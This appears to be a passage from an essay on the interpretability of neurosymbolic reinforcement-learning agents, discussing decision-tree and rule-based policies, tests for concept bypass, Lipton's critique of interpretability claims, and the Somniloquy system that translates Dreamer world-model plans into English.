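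Systematic errors could be more serious than random ones. If a detector learned to estimate the flickering ball's height from the opponent's paddle, the decision tree would refer to the ball and look correct, even though the detector was relying on the paddle. This matters for agents that use a trained detector, like those in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024). A simple check is to move the opponent's paddle in the image while leaving the ball in place. The ball's reported position should not change.

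The number of rules also matters. A decision tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, but each decision takes at most ten comparisons, so a person could follow any single decision without being able to grasp the whole tree. Weighted rules are harder to follow, since several can apply at once. As Sha and colleagues acknowledge, if one of EXPIL's rules recommends jumping to avoid the enemy and another recommends going right to get the key, learned weights decide between them. The rules don't explain why one is preferred. We could test whether people can follow weighted rules by giving them the rules and asking them to predict the agent's next action, as in the comprehension trials. The test should include many states in which the rules disagree.

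An agent that plans, like the one in the lava-crossing task, also searches through possible sequences of moves. With four possible moves at each step, there are over a million possible ten-step plans. A reader can check every step of the chosen plan against the rules and still not know why the planner rejected the others. If the reader runs a specific alternative through the same model and the model predicts a better result, the agent's choice was due to a limitation of the search, such as a time limit, and the rules alone can't explain it.

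Finally, information may bypass the symbols, for example through concept leakage. Some agents with concept bottlenecks also have an extra channel that passes unnamed information to the part that selects actions. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately left this channel out.

The SCoBots experiments also show that a network may not need the concepts we give it. Removing the relations made SCoBots with decision trees worse in six of the nine games, but it significantly affected the network versions in only one, because a network can recalculate relations from positions. So even if a network has "distance to the ball" as an input, that is poor evidence that its decisions depend on that input.

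Two tests can detect a bypass. Let c be the values of all the concepts and rules(c) the action that the printed rules recommend:

```
Change c to c′ and keep the picture:   action should be rules(c′)
Change the picture and keep c:         action should stay the same
```

In Pong, we could set the ball's height to a value above the agent's paddle and change nothing else. If the rules give "up" as the action but the paddle stays still, something other than the printed rules is choosing the action, such as a network that the tree only approximates. The combination of values should be one that could occur in a real game, because a network may behave oddly on impossible inputs.

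### Symbols as a shared language

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for wanting symbols in AI systems. A system may need them for its own reasoning, and people need them to communicate with the system. The researchers regard the first as an open question but find the second compelling either way, since people cannot get by without symbols. They conclude that AI systems should maintain a symbolic interface for people, even if the systems' internal reasoning takes some other form.

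The correction in Pong shows what a shared language makes possible. A person could understand the problem as "it follows the opponent" and fix it by removing one item from a list. It would be much harder to give the same instruction to a network that receives only pixels.

But the instruction worked because the agent made its decisions using the list. If the symbols had been only an interface, with a separate network choosing the actions, removing "opponent" from the list might have changed the explanations but not the behaviour. The shared-language argument is a convincing case for giving people symbols, but it doesn't show that a system with such an interface is transparent, so the two tests for a bypass would still be necessary.

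### Lipton's objection

*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) concludes that researchers have to work for interpretability and can't assume it from the type of model they chose. Researchers often make this assumption about logic programs and decision trees. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that many papers call their models interpretable without further argument, even though the term has several meanings. He questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

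Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced afterwards. Transparency can apply to the whole model or to its parts, and a model can have one kind without the other. Each of EXPIL's 101 rules for Loot may be easy to understand, but few people could keep all of them and their weights in mind. A small neural network with three inputs might be easier to predict than a large logic program.

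The Pong results partly support Lipton's objection. The most readable input led to the worst scores against a lazy opponent, so readability doesn't guarantee good reasoning. But the decision tree revealed a shortcut that importance maps had obscured. The type of model affects how easily people can find mistakes, although someone still has to look for them.

The Pong case also fits Lipton's view, quoted in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), that people want interpretability because of a mismatch between a model's formal objective and its users' real goals. Following the opponent barely hurt the agent's performance in ordinary Pong. It was a mistake only because people wanted an agent that could return the ball whatever the opponent did, which the score didn't measure.

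### Translating plans from an unreadable model

Some researchers leave the internal representation unreadable and translate it into English. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) does this with a system called Somniloquy. It builds on Dreamer, a world model that represents each state as a long list of numbers that have no individual meaning. Dreamer can predict many steps ahead without acting, and Somniloquy turns a sequence of predicted states into a description of what the agent will do and what will happen as a result.

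The translator learns from a narrator, a program that the researchers wrote for each environment. During training, the narrator reads the simulator's true state and describes each stretch of play in words. The translator learns to produce the same description from Dreamer's numbers. After training, the translator works without the narrator.

Dreamer's trained policy selects each action, and these plans are predictions of what the policy will do over the next 16 steps, not the result of a search. A person reading a translated plan can learn that a robot is about to carry red wine across a new carpet, but not why the robot chose that route. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge the difference between translating a plan and explaining it.

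To validate a translation, they carry out the plan, have the narrator describe what happened, and compare that description with the translation. They score the match with BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words the two texts share. They report high scores in Crafter, a simple survival game, and somewhat lower and more variable scores in a simulated kitchen.

This measure gives little weight to a single wrong word, even if that word is crucial. Suppose the correct description is "the robot will take two tablets from the box and give them to the patient". A translation with "ten" in place of "two" would score about 0.80. "The robot will give the patient two tablets from the box" has the right dose but would score only about 0.37. The narrator's fixed phrasing should make harmless rewording rare, but the measure would still penalize wrong words too little. Checking each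 important fact separately, such as the object, the quantity and the destination, would be better.

A more basic problem is that the comparison tests the translator and the world model together. If the description doesn't match what happened, the translation may be wrong, or it may be an accurate translation of a wrong prediction. Barker and Leonetti call this a main limitation. The agent's success doesn't settle which is wrong, because an agent can play well with a weak world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) found this by testing the world models of five agents separately from the agents, and the gap was widespread across 26 Atari games.

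A match can also mislead, because the translator learns from descriptions of real events and might describe what usually happens in a situation even when the world model predicts something else. The description would then be correct without being a faithful translation of the model's prediction.

Somniloquy's other experiment gives more direct evidence for a few phrases. The researchers trained four policies entirely inside the world model, with a reward whenever the translation included a goal such as going to the red key. All four reached their goals every time in the real environment, so the model and the translator must both have been fairly reliable for these goals. However, the environment was a small fixed grid, and the goals used the narrator's own wording.

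Dreamer could also help separate the two kinds of error because, like Latplan, it can decode its states into pictures. People could describe the pictures without seeing the translation or the real outcome. Cases where the world model is wrong would be the most useful. For example, if the pictures show a cup on the table but the real cup falls to the floor, a faithful translation should have the cup on the table.
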